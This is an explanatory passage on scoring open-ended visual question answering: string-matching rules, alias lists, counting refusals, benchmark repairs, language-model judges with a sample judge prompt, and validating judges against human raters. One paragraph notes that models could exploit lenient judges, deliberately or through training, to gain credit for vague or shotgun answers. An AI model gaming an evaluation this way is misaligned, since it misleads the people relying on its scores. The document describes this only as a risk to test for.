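When an alias list is incomplete, a scorer can fall back on looser comparisons. *IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) applies four of them in order. Its passages come from people's spoken memories, each with one name removed that a model has to supply. For example, the reference answer for a passage about a surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii is "Attack on Pearl Harbor".

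- **Exact match** ignores only capital letters and spaces at the ends.
- **Alias match** also accepts any alias listed in Wikidata, a free knowledge base. "NYC" passes for "New York City".
- **Containment match** also accepts an answer that is part of the reference, or the reverse. "Pearl Harbor" passes for "Attack on Pearl Harbor".
- **Jaccard match** also accepts an answer that shares enough words with the reference.

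Jaccard similarity is the number of words the two names share, divided by the number of distinct words across both names. The answer passes if the result is at least 0.5.

Applied to the stadium, with the five aliases from Freebase, the four levels work as follows:

| Answer, with "Sun Life Stadium" as the reference | Correct? | Strictest level that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Sun Life Stadium | yes | Exact |
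| Joe Robbie Stadium | yes | Alias |
| Hard Rock Stadium | yes | None |
| stadium | too vague | Containment |
| Sun Devil Stadium | no | Jaccard |

If the reference is "Sun Life Stadium", the wrong answer "Sun Devil Stadium" passes with a score of exactly 0.5, because the two names share two of their four distinct words. "Hard Rock Stadium" is another name for the same building, but it fails because it shares only one of five. "University of Nevada" also scores 0.5 against "University of Minnesota" and passes.

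Containment matching, which accepts an answer that appears inside the reference, can accept wrong names. "Niger" passes for "Nigeria", and "World War I" passes for "World War II". Matching only whole words would prevent both errors, but "stadium" would still pass for the name of a particular stadium. The benchmark's own example, "Pearl Harbor", also needs care because it is a place and the reference is an event.

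Alias match fails less often. It can accept an ambiguous abbreviation, such as "LA" for Los Angeles or Louisiana, and it has the problem with nicknames described above. Its main weakness is that alias lists are incomplete. Only 51.2% of the entries in IRC-Bench have any alias, and the benchmark uses only the English ones, so it would reject "Москва" for Moscow.

The best system that names the missing entity without a list to choose from, a specially trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 38.9% with exact match, 41.4% with aliases, 47.9% with containment and 51.6% with Jaccard. The choice of rule therefore changes the score for the same answers by almost 13 points. Containment and Jaccard add about 10 of those points, but they can accept a different place or event, and the percentages don't show how many of the additional answers were right. Aperstein and colleagues use the alias score as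 their main result, which is a sensible choice for names in VQA too. The answers that only the two looser rules accept are worth checking by hand.

### Different people with the same name

Even exact match can accept the wrong person when two people share a name. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, collected names of people from the Mongol world as recorded in different languages and scripts, and asked models whether two names belonged to the same person. In one pair, both names were Oghul Qaimish, written identically, but they belonged to different people.

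Five such pairs had identical names but referred to different people. Five models judged each pair, and none of the 25 decisions was correct when the models saw only the names. When the models also saw a short description of each person, with details such as dates, family or office from historical sources, 24 of the 25 decisions were correct, and in the remaining case the model declined to decide.

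The zero needs careful interpretation because Chen and Zhang let models answer that a case was ambiguous and counted that answer as a failure. Four of the models gave it for most pairs of names. Only Qwen3-8B never gave it, so it must have judged the names in each of the five pairs to belong to one person. Five pairs is a very small sample, but the reason for the failure doesn't depend on the number, since two identical names contain nothing that could distinguish the people they belong to.

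In VQA, the photograph shows which person the question is about, but the scorer usually receives only the answer. A model that identifies the actor Michael B. Jordan as "Michael Jordan" may have left out an initial or mistaken him for the basketball player. The Jaccard rule accepts the answer in both cases because the names share two of three words. A follow-up question about the person's profession would distinguish these errors.

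In the same study, string rules did poorly at matching names across scripts. On 316 pairs of names, half for the same person and half for different people, exact match after normalisation was right 48.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Edit distance was right 53.2% of the time, or 59.8% after a program converted every name to Latin letters. These are medieval names with unusually varied spellings, so modern names should be easier to match. Even so, storing the name in each script a model might use is safer than relying on conversion.

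### What the rejected names turn out to be

A rejected name can be either a false negative or a real mistake. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds while building a test of factual knowledge. The test keeps an image only if a vision-language model first correctly names what it shows. A program checks the model's answer against the reference and a list of paraphrases that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance.

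Pixtral-12B, one of the models in the test, failed this step on about 24% of the images. Venhoff and colleagues read 100 of the rejected answers and found four kinds:

| Kind | Reference | Model's answer | Who made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase mismatch | FotoArtFestival | 6 Foto Art Festival | The scorer |
| Imprecise answer | City Point, Wisconsin | Jackson County | Depends on the question |
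| Similar but different thing | SS Monterey | RMS Mauretania | The model |
| Unrelated answer | Grand Palace Hotel | European Union | The model |

The festival answer is the same kind of false negative as "Air France", with a number added. Containment would reject it because of the spaces, but ANLS gives it 0.79. The two ships are different, so no alias list should make them match. The hotel had a European Union flag on it, and the model apparently took the flag to be the subject of the picture. This is a real error, although the model read the flag correctly.

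"Jackson County" is the hardest answer to mark. City Point is a town in that county, but the prompt asked for the specific name of the thing shown, so the answer is wrong. It would be reasonable for a question such as "Where is this?"

The study doesn't give the number of each kind. It lists paraphrase mismatches among the most frequent failures but then calls them infrequent, though it is clear that unrelated answers were rare. Every ten paraphrase mismatches among the 100 would correspond to about 2.4% of all images. The share of images that the scorer wrongly rejected is therefore below 24%.

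A wrong rejection did little harm here, because the program skipped the image and continued until it had 1,000 usable questions for each model. In an ordinary benchmark, the same rejection would count as a wrong answer.

### Recognising something and naming it

A model can recognise a plant without giving the name in the reference answer. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* while studying why models fail questions about the things in a picture. They first asked open questions such as "What is the plant in the image?", but aliases, partial names and broader categories made the answers hard to mark, so they switched to yes-or-no questions.

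For each image, the model gets four yes-or-no questions, one with the correct name and three with wrong names of the same kind. If the image shows a mammal, for example, the wrong names are also mammals. The model passes if it answers yes to the correct name and no to the other three. A model that always gives the same answer fails. Random guessing passes at most about 11% of the time, which happens when the model answers yes a quarter of the time.

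The check removes the matching problem, since the program compares only "yes" and "no". It is easier than naming, because the prompt supplies the name. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass while recognising the subject too coarsely to answer the question. For example, a model that sees a moth can reject "grasshopper" without knowing the species. Using wrong names from the same genus, or names of people who look alike, would make the check stricter.

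When a model passes the check but still answers a factual question wrongly, Vo and colleagues repeat the question with the name in it. For example, "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?" They tested four open models on 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings (PopVQA) and 2,116 about animals and plants (iNaturalist). The table gives the lowest and highest share among the models.

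| What happened | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the yes/no check | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Passed, and answered correctly only when the question gave the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Passed, but was wrong even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Answered the original question correctly | up to 34.9% | up to 20.8% |

Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image, so the remaining questions are harder than usual. The shares apply to this set, not to VQA in general.

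The second row shows a failure that better matching cannot fix. In these cases the model accepts the right name for the picture and has learned the fact, but doesn't combine the two. Venhoff and colleagues found the same failure with a different test. They used only images that a model had already named correctly. They compared the model's accuracy on a factual question about the image with the accuracy of its underlying language model when given the name in words. For models without a separate language model, they gave the same model the name in words.

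| Model | Given the name | Given the image | Given the image, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 56% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the image than with the name. Venhoff and colleagues traced the loss in the LLaVA models to how late the models identified what the image showed. The models did this only in the middle or late layers, but a language model retrieves facts about a name in its early layers, the first steps of its computation. Copying the early results for the written name into the LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average. Reasoning in words helped most models, probably because the model writes the name down and can then use it as text.

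Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Evaluating Multimodal Knowledge Reasoning Consistency of Multimodal Large Language Models*, counted only questions for which a model had correctly named the person or thing in the image and correctly answered the factual question in text. GPT-4o answered the combined question correctly 86.4% of the time, LLaVA-NeXT 74.6% and Qwen2-VL 74.4%. The study matched answers against lists of aliases, so names missing from those lists are unlikely to explain most of the remaining failures.

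These models are old by current standards, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones. But the results are a reason not to treat every rejected answer about a recognisable person as a matching error. If a model is asked which team a pictured player belonged to and gives the wrong team, changing the accepted answers would not make it right. Asking the model to name the player, and then asking about the player by name, shows which step failed.

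### When a model declines to name a person

Some developers train or instruct their models not to identify real people from their faces. Exact match scores the resulting refusals as zero, the same as wrong names. The two need to be treated differently, because a refusal may follow the developer's rule and is weak evidence of whether the model could have recognised the person.

Rules on naming people in photographs differ between developers and can change between versions of one model. A published result should therefore give the exact version, the date of the test and the developer's policy at that time. Separating photographs that contain a caption, name tag or team shirt also helps, because a model may name someone from written evidence but refuse to do so from a face.

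Chen and Zhang's treatment of ambiguous cases provides a suitable way to count refusals. It uses three numbers:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

refusal rate = refusals / all questions

accuracy when answering = correct answers / (all questions − refusals)

In the test with names alone, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to decide on 94.0% of the pairs and was right on all the rest, which gave it an accuracy of only 6.0%. Qwen3-8B never declined and was right 67.1% of the time. Accuracy alone would make Luna look far less capable than Qwen3-8B, when the main difference was how often each model decided.

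An invented example shows how this works for photographs. Two models each see 200 well-known people:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 108 | 12 | 80 | 54% | 90% |
| Model B | 140 | 60 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

Model B is more useful to someone who needs a name each time, and Model A gives fewer wrong names. Neither figure shows which model recognises people better, because Model A may have declined to answer the hardest cases. A fairer comparison uses only the 120 people whom both models named. If Model B is right about 105 of them, or 87.5%, the two models are almost equally accurate on those people.

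To count refusals, the scorer can search for phrases such as "can't identify". This catches many of them, and a person can check a sample of the remaining answers that scored zero. Containment matching would give full marks to the reply "I can't confirm whether this is Serena Williams" when that is the correct name.

Refusals can distort the other tests too. A model that won't confirm a person's identity fails the yes/no check, so Vo and colleagues' rule would count that person as unknown to it. A test like Venhoff and colleagues' would drop the images that such a model declines to name, leaving few people in the set. Venhoff and colleagues saw no bias towards any subject among Pixtral-12B's rejected images, but that finding applies only to that model.

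When a question is about the picture and not about identity, such as who is taller, asking for the person's position instead of their name avoids most refusals. Refusals on questions that depend on who the person is should be reported in a separate column.

### When the question doesn't say which name it wants

Accepting more names for the same answer can't help if the question leaves the type of answer open. For "In which country or region does this animal live?", the reference answer may be "North America" or "United States", which are not aliases. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in InfoSeek and in Encyclopedic VQA (E-VQA), a benchmark of detailed questions about species and landmarks. Systems tested on these benchmarks look up an article about the thing in the picture and answer from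 it.

| Problem | InfoSeek | E-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied article doesn't support the reference | 22% | 1% |
| The question allows several answers | 47% | 59% |

The first problem is common in InfoSeek because its answers come from Wikidata, while the systems read Wikipedia. One question asks for the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The reference is "10 foot", but the supplied article doesn't mention the elevation. In other cases the sources disagree slightly, as with a McLaren car that weighs 1,302 kg in the reference and 1,301 kg in the article. A system that finds the right page and reads it correctly is then marked wrong.

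The questions most often leave out how specific a place answer should be, which affects 30.3% of InfoSeek and 27.5% of E-VQA. Others leave out which property they mean. For example, the answer to "How big can this plant become?" could be a height or a width. For an E-VQA question about when a bird mates, the reference answer is "Spring", but the article also supports "late April" to "June".

Ma and colleagues used two language models to check the references against the articles. They removed a question if both models found no support for its reference, corrected references that contradicted the article, and added the missing detail to vague questions. The question about the bird became "Which season during the year is the mating period?" They then ran the same systems on 1,924 InfoSeek questions before and after the repairs:

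| System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9 | 43.6 |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| IBA | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 |

IBA scored 7.9 points higher on the repaired benchmark than on the original, moving from 2.8 points behind ReflectiVA to 4.3 ahead. It also came within 1.2 points of Wiki-PRF, which had led it by 10.4. The change in ranking matters when choosing a design because IBA is the simpler system. It first names the thing in the picture and then picks the most relevant passage, without special training, while ReflectiVA relies on a model trained to judge the passages.

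To find out which repairs mattered, Ma and colleagues took the 664 questions for which EchoSight had chosen a passage from the right article:

| What they repaired | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 353 | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| Question and reference | 241 | 34.0 | 45.2 |
| Only the reference | 70 | 44.2 | 44.3 |

These figures imply about 80 more correct answers, of which 53 came from questions where only the wording had changed. A corrected reference helps only if the system had already given exactly that answer, whereas a clearer question can lead the system to pick the section of the article on the right property and to answer at the reference's level of detail. For the McLaren, the repaired question asked for the dry weight, and EchoSight then chose the section on the car's design and gave the right figure.

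The comparison is limited because the three groups contain different questions, and the last has only 70, so chance alone could hide a gain of several points. It also leaves out the questions that Ma and colleagues removed because the article didn't support the reference. When they checked 100 of those by hand, the systems had answered none correctly. Bad references therefore lower InfoSeek systems' scores by many points, but Ma and colleagues dealt with those cases by removing the questions.

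On E-VQA the same repairs changed each system's score by at most 1.2 points, although Ma and colleagues had rewritten 48.5% of the questions. One likely reason is that the first search result was the right article for only 13.4% of the questions, compared with 43.5% in InfoSeek, and a clearer question helps little when the system has the wrong article. Ma and colleagues also scored E-VQA with a program that compares meanings, which may already have accepted some differently worded answers.

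Some repaired questions remain faulty. Two doctoral students answered a sample using the correct passages and agreed with the reference 91.5% of the time on InfoSeek and 92.9% on E-VQA. One disagreement was over the year the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened. The reference answer was 1916, but the passage gave only the construction dates, 1909 to 1916, so a careful reader could not have known the opening year.

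## Letting a language model decide whether two answers match

Even with alias lists and clearer questions, string rules reject some correct answers, such as "a man" when the reference is "male". To accept them, a scorer has to compare meanings. Researchers first tried numerical measures of text similarity, then judge models, which read the answer and the reference and decide whether they mean the same thing.

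### Why similarity scores fail on short answers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, and programs usually compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. "Sofa" and "couch" score high this way, although they share only one letter.

Opposites also get high similarity scores, because people use them in similar sentences. Mañas and colleagues give the examples of "the man on the left" with "the man on the right", and "there is a dog" with "there is no dog". The one word that differs in each pair decides whether the answer is right. Ji, Si and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering* that VQA makes this worse. An answer and its reference respond to the same question, so they share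 much of their meaning even when the answer is wrong.

Mañas and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, multiplied here by 100, to measure how well each scoring method agreed with their human raters. A value of 100 means the method and the raters ranked the answers in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, and S-BERTScore compares one embedding for each whole text.

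| Method | All questions | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 31.47 | 75.76 | 28.93 |
| S-BERTScore | 56.61 | 83.62 | 52.53 |
| VQA accuracy | 60.13 | 91.37 | 56.64 |
| VQA accuracy with edit distance | 63.91 | 89.56 | 59.33 |
| Judge model, Flan-T5 | 64.99 | 78.32 | 63.24 |
| Judge model, GPT-3.5 | 68.91 | 88.40 | 65.72 |

These results are from 2023, and current judges are much stronger. BERTScore did worst, probably because it was built to compare full sentences and a one-word answer contains little text to compare. Edit distance was a simple improvement on exact matching, but it gives partial credit to a count with a wrong digit.

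On yes/no questions, VQA accuracy outperformed every judge. In 38.42% of these questions, the ten references included both "yes" and "no", so the judge saw contradictory answers. The judges could also accept an answer of the wrong type, such as "tile" for "Is the floor made of wood?", which the raters marked wrong. Adding a strongly worded rule to the prompt helped only slightly. Exact match is therefore better for yes/no questions.

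Training can improve embeddings for this task. Ji and colleagues collected 3,592 answers to VQA questions and had three people score each one from 0 to 10. The best ready-made embedding model reached a correlation of 44.2 with those scores, and a model they trained on VQA answers reached 58.1. The most useful training examples paired answers with their synonyms and antonyms. Leaving these out lowered the correlation for a smaller version of the trained model from 56.4 to 40.4.

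They also found that ready-made embeddings favour short answers. Two embedding models ranked LXMERT, an older model that answers in a word or two, above mPLUG-Owl, which answers in sentences. In several examples, a sentence containing the correct answer scored lower than a wrong or less accurate word.

### A judge from 2023, step by step

The judge of Mañas and colleagues reads text only. It works like this for the photograph of a cat on a sofa, where seven annotators wrote "couch", two wrote "sofa" and one wrote "futon":

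1. A program collects the question, the references and the model's answer.
2. It removes any reference that is less than a quarter as common as the most common one. A quarter of seven is 1.75, so "futon" goes and "sofa" stays.
3. It writes a prompt with a description of the task and eight worked examples. There is one set of examples for yes/no questions and another for all other questions.
4. The judge writes its reason, followed by a rating of 1 for incorrect, 2 for ambiguous or incomplete, or 3 for correct.
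5. The program reads the last character and computes score = (rating − 1)/2, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

The worked examples show the judge how strict to be. "Fruit" gets a 1 when the reference is "apple", because it leaves out what the question asks for. "A few" gets a 2 when the references are "two", "three" and "four". "Horse" gets a 3 when the reference is "Horse statue", because the question asks what type of sculpture it is.

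Mañas and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time, using the Flan-T5 judge and a separate set of answers.

| Version of the judge | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|
| Full design | 66.74 |
| Four examples instead of eight | 65.40 |
| One example | 59.07 |
| No written reason | 65.57 |
| Rare references kept | 64.89 |
| Image caption added | 66.94 |

Having the judge write a reason helped considerably on VQAv2, which has ten references per question, and hurt slightly on Visual Genome, which has one. This may be because the judge has more to reason about when the references disagree.

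The judge accepted many correct answers that had been marked wrong under VQA accuracy, such as "american" for a flag whose references were "usa" and "united states of america", and "aquatic" for an ecological system that annotators had called "water" and "lake".

The GPT-3.5 judge had no advantage over VQA accuracy, however, for BLIP models trained on VQA data and tested on VQAv2 and OK-VQA. In the three pairings, the correlations with human raters were 84.85, 70.38 and 68.84 for VQA accuracy, and 83.63, 69.97 and 67.57 for the judge. These models were wrong more often than the others, with an average human score of 0.53 against 0.76. VQA accuracy is good at rejecting wrong answers, but the judge accepted some that named the object without answering the question. For example, it marked "sink" as correct for "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as correct for "What does this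 device generally do?"

A judge's leniency therefore matters most for weak models, because they produce more wrong answers that it could accept. On Visual Genome, which has only one reference answer per question, the judge's score was much higher even for a BLIP model, at 58.47 against 41.90.

### How judges improved

*Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets* (Ging, Bravo and Brox, 2024) compared scoring methods on 1,000 VQAv2 questions. The answers came from BLIP-2, which averaged 1.6 words per answer, and LLaVA, which averaged 12.6. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 against a single reference answer. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

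| Method | Short answers (BLIP-2) | Long answers (LLaVA) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| Llama 2, five examples | 0.943 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Llama 2, no examples | 0.733 | 0.865 | 0.798 |
| Containment | 0.917 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| Exact match | 0.837 | 0.000 | 0.525 |
| BERTScore | 0.357 | −0.081 | 0.223 |

Exact match had a correlation of zero for LLaVA because it rejected the model's full-sentence answers, whether right or wrong. Containment did nearly as well as Llama 2 and cost almost nothing, whereas GPT-4 cost about $3.66 per 1,000 answers at the time.

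GPT-4's 0.972 is not directly comparable to the 2023 judge's much weaker 68.91, because the two studies gave their human raters different tasks. Raters in the 2023 study saw the image but not the references, whereas Ging and colleagues showed their raters only the reference and told them not to imagine what the image looked like. Their raters therefore did the same task as the judge, on questions where the original annotators had mostly agreed. They also agreed with one another much more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 93 compared with 62 for the 2023 raters.

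ChatGPT did badly in the tests by Ji and colleagues, with an average correlation of 20.3. This may be partly because they excluded every answer identical to its reference. Those answers are easy to score, and including them raises any method's correlation.

Later models are much better at judging whether answers match. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested judges on questions without images. They gave a model a multiple-choice question without its options, then asked a second model whether the first model's free-form answer matched the reference.

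The first test used hard mathematics problems, whose answers a rule-based program can check. Scott's π, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, measured agreement with the program's verdicts. Given the reference answer, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, reached 0.98. Without the reference, DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.72, because solving a problem is harder than comparing two answers.

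For science and general knowledge, no program could determine which answers were correct, so two of the researchers graded 800 answers to MMLU-Pro and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, searching the web where necessary. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 and 126 questions respectively. On these, recent large judges agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges that were not given a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of these were wrong answers that they accepted.

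These results should carry over well to VQA questions with one correct answer, such as counts, names and text on signs. They are weaker evidence for questions like "What are the sticks for?", because the researchers removed questions with several right answers. Such questions were the largest group among the false negatives that Mañas and colleagues sorted by hand.

### How benchmarks use judges in 2026

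Many scorers run a string rule first and call a judge only for the answers the rule rejects. This saves computation and makes the result depend less on the judge. Exact match is a safer first step than containment, which would accept "It is not a couch" for the reference answer "couch" without calling the judge.

Others send every answer to the judge. Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, ask models to answer a question and mark the part of the image that supports the answer. A text-only judge, Qwen2.5-14B, sees the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. They compared three scoring methods with human judgments on 250 answers:

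| Method | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.864 |

Exact match agreed with the human raters on 52% of the answers, but only because it rejected all 250 and about 130 of them were wrong. The sample had nearly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the cheaper judge's kappa of 0.840 corresponds to about 92% agreement. GPT-5.4 agreed with the raters on 93.2%, or about three more answers, which is too small a difference to justify its higher cost.

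A third approach is to let several judges vote. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, test knowledge questions about images and take the majority verdict of GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. The aim is to reduce the bias of any single judge. If each judge is wrong on a share e of the answers and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on

3e²(1 − e) + e³

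If three judges each make mistakes 8% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong 1.8% of the time. But judges make many of the same mistakes, because they all get the same references and none of them gets the image. If their mistakes coincided completely, the majority would still be wrong 8% of the time. Voting helps most when only one judge misreads an answer or favours its own developer's models. Such favouritism is a real risk here, because all three judges are among the 21 models that the benchmark tests.

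Most current judges mark answers right or wrong instead of rating them, so the prompt has to specify how to treat vague and incomplete answers. Chandak and colleagues' prompt requires an answer to contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog" but not the reverse. The answer may add other correct possibilities, and a number must be within 1% of the reference. The prompt instructs the judge only to compare the two answers, not to assess whether the response is correct.

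Some of these rules need changing for VQA. The judge cannot see the picture, so it would accept "Labrador" for a dog of another breed. The 1% tolerance has the same problem with years as relaxed accuracy, because 2010 is only about 0.2% away from 2014.

### A sample prompt

A judge prompt for short-answer VQA could look like this. The program adds the question, the references and the model's answer at the end, along with a left-to-right list of the people in the image and a tolerance for numbers if the benchmark has them.

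> Decide whether a model's answer to a question about an image matches a reference answer. You cannot see the image.
>
> 1. Treat the references as correct. Do not answer the question yourself.
> 2. Accept different wording, such as "sofa" for "couch". Reject an answer that is vaguer than the reference, such as "fruit" for "apple".
> 3. Reject an answer that lists alternatives without choosing one, such as "a couch or a bed".
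> 4. If the answer adds an item or detail that no reference confirms, such as "brown dog" for "dog", choose CHECK.
> 5. Accept another name or spelling for the same person, place or thing. If the name could also mean someone or something else, choose CHECK. If the question asks what a sign says, accept only the words on the sign.
> 6. "Left" and "right" mean the viewer's left and right unless the question says otherwise. Never accept one for the other. Use the list of people to match a name with a position, or choose CHECK if there is no list.
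> 7. Treat "4" and "four" as equal. Counts, years, codes and prices must be exact. For other numbers, use the tolerance if there is one.
> 8. If the answer declines to answer, choose REFUSED, even if it mentions the right answer. If a reference also says that nobody can answer the question, choose CORRECT.
>
> Give your reason in one sentence. Then write one word on the last line: CORRECT, INCORRECT, CHECK or REFUSED.

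The score is still binary. CORRECT counts as 1, and INCORRECT and REFUSED count as 0, with refusals also reported separately. A person looks at the image and decides the CHECK cases. Three answers show how a judge that follows the rules should decide:

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who among the people in the image is the eldest? | Person in the left | Venus Williams | CORRECT |
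| When does support for legalization reach the peak? | 2014 | 2010 | INCORRECT |
| Who is the woman on the right? | Serena Williams | I can't confirm whether this is Serena Williams. | REFUSED |

In the first case, the list of people gives Venus Williams and then Serena Williams, so the name and the position refer to the same person. Without the list, the verdict would be CHECK, because the judge may have learned that Venus is the elder sister but has no information about where she is standing.

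The second answer fails because rule 7 requires exact years. The third is a refusal under rule 8, even though it contains the reference.

### Objections to judges

The most obvious objection is that the judge doesn't see the image. Mañas and colleagues checked whether they could mark 100 answers from the references alone. They needed the image for 12 and found it helpful for another 11, mostly where the annotators had missed a valid answer. The references usually contain enough information because the people who wrote them had seen the image. This also explains why captions barely improved their judge.

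Still, 12 in 100 is more than the gap between many pairs of models. A judge that can see the image could settle some of these cases, but it might answer the question itself and make the same visual mistake as the model it is marking. Sending the CHECK cases to a person avoids this.

Errors in the references also cause errors in judging. For example, a judge that relies on the mistaken GQA reference about the door and the logo will reject the correct answer "no". Telling the judge to ignore the references would probably do more harm, since DeepSeek-V3 was much less reliable on mathematics without them. With ten references, the program can drop the rare ones, but with only one, someone has to look at the image to find the mistake. The 2024 and 2025 studies found high agreement between judges and people, but those people also worked from the references, so the agreement doesn't rule out this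 kind of error.

A third concern is that judges are too lenient with long answers. In an example from Ging and colleagues, the question asks which vegetables are to the left of a bowl, and the reference is "carrots". LLaVA answered "carrots and green beans", wrongly adding the green beans. Containment and Llama 2 gave the answer full marks, while GPT-4 gave it 0.25. GPT-4 didn't have the image either, so it would have given the same score if the green beans had been there. Under rule 4 of the sample prompt, a person would decide.

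Models could exploit this leniency, deliberately or as a result of training. Ging and colleagues found that answering every VQAv2 question with the 20 most common training answers scored 59.91% under containment. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether their judges wrongly accept vague or multiple answers, and their rule allowing extra correct possibilities could let some through. Developers can reduce this risk by passing only the short final answer to the judge, as Chandak and colleagues did for models that reason at length. They can also give the judge a batch of deliberately bad answers, such as the list of 20, and count how many it accepts.

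Finally, a judge's verdicts can change from one version of the model to the next. If a developer updates or withdraws a model that it offers only as an online service, nobody can reproduce the old scores. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this, and setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes its verdicts more repeatable. Chandak and colleagues ranked models with three different judges and found no statistically significant changes in the order, though the rankings were not identical. They also saw no sign that judges favoured their own answers. A small difference between two papers' results may still come from their judges, so anyone comparing a new model with an old one should save the old answers and run the same judge on both sets.

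### Checking a judge against people

A judge that works well on one benchmark may fail on another with different types of answer, so developers should test theirs on their own data. Ye and colleagues did this for the judge in their audit. A practical check has five steps:

1. Choose at least 250 answers, including some from each model and each type of question. Include answers that the official rule accepted as well as ones it rejected.
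2. Have two people mark each answer while looking at the image, the question and the references. Ask them to record separately whether the answer matches a reference and whether it is right for the image.
3. Let them discuss their disagreements, but keep the original marks to measure how well they agreed.
4. Run the judge on the same answers and count its mistakes in each direction.
5. If the results lead to changes in the prompt, test the new prompt on different answers. Mañas and colleagues designed their judge on 4,000 answers that they kept out of the final test.

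The two marks in step 2 show where an error comes from. If a wrong verdict contradicts the first mark, the judge misread the text. If it agrees with the first mark but contradicts the second, the reference is wrong or incomplete, and a better judge would not help.

In this invented example, people and a judge have marked 200 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 134 | 6 |
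| People reject | 10 | 50 |

The judge agrees with the people on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%. That number alone can mislead, because a judge that accepted everything would agree on 70%. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If p is the share of answers that the people accept, q is the share that the judge accepts and m is their average, then

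chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

Here p is 0.70, q is 0.72 and m is 0.71, so chance agreement is 0.59 and π is 0.81. A judge that accepted every answer would have a π of −0.18. The natural comparison is the π between the two people, computed from their original marks. If that is also about 0.8, it would be hard to recognise a better judge with these labels.

The two kinds of error need separate rates. The judge wrongly rejects 6 of 140 correct answers (4.3%) and wrongly accepts 10 of 60 incorrect ones (16.7%). For this model the errors nearly cancel out, so the judged accuracy is 72% and the true accuracy is 70%. For a weaker model with a true accuracy of 30%, the same error rates would give a judged accuracy of about 40%. The measured gap between the two models would be about 32 points instead of 40. The 2023 judge lost its advantage on the BLIP models in a similar way.

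The rate of wrongly accepted answers is also the less certain of the two because it rests on only 60 cases. With 10 errors in 60, the true rate could be from 9% to 28%. A sample with as many wrong answers as right ones, like the one in *VISTAQA*, estimates both rates about equally well. Developers should calculate the rates separately for each model and answer type if they have enough labels, and repeat the check whenever they change the judge or its prompt.

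## Checking the marked errors and correcting the score

A judge model or a person can also recheck answers that a benchmark has already scored, usually by reading the answers marked wrong, counting the acceptable ones and raising the official score to match. Ye and colleagues did this for six models on six benchmarks. Their results show how much an official score can understate a model's accuracy and where a corrected score can go wrong.

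### An audit of 37,000 errors

Ye and colleagues ran four open models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) on more than 41,000 questions. They also ran two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on samples of 500 questions from ST-VQA and TextVQA and 200 from each of the other benchmarks. The official rules marked 37,033 answers wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, a text-only judge, used the question and the references to decide whether each of these answers meant the same as a reference.

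People then reviewed 570 of these errors, drawn from every benchmark, model and answer type. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances (its precision), and the judge had accepted 95.5% of the answers they accepted (its recall). The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so correcting the judge's count for both, by multiplying it by 0.976 and dividing by 0.955, raises it by about 2%. This would add only 0.2 points to InternVL3's corrected score on ST-VQA. The adjustment is approximate because precision falls on benchmarks where few of the marked errors are acceptable answers.

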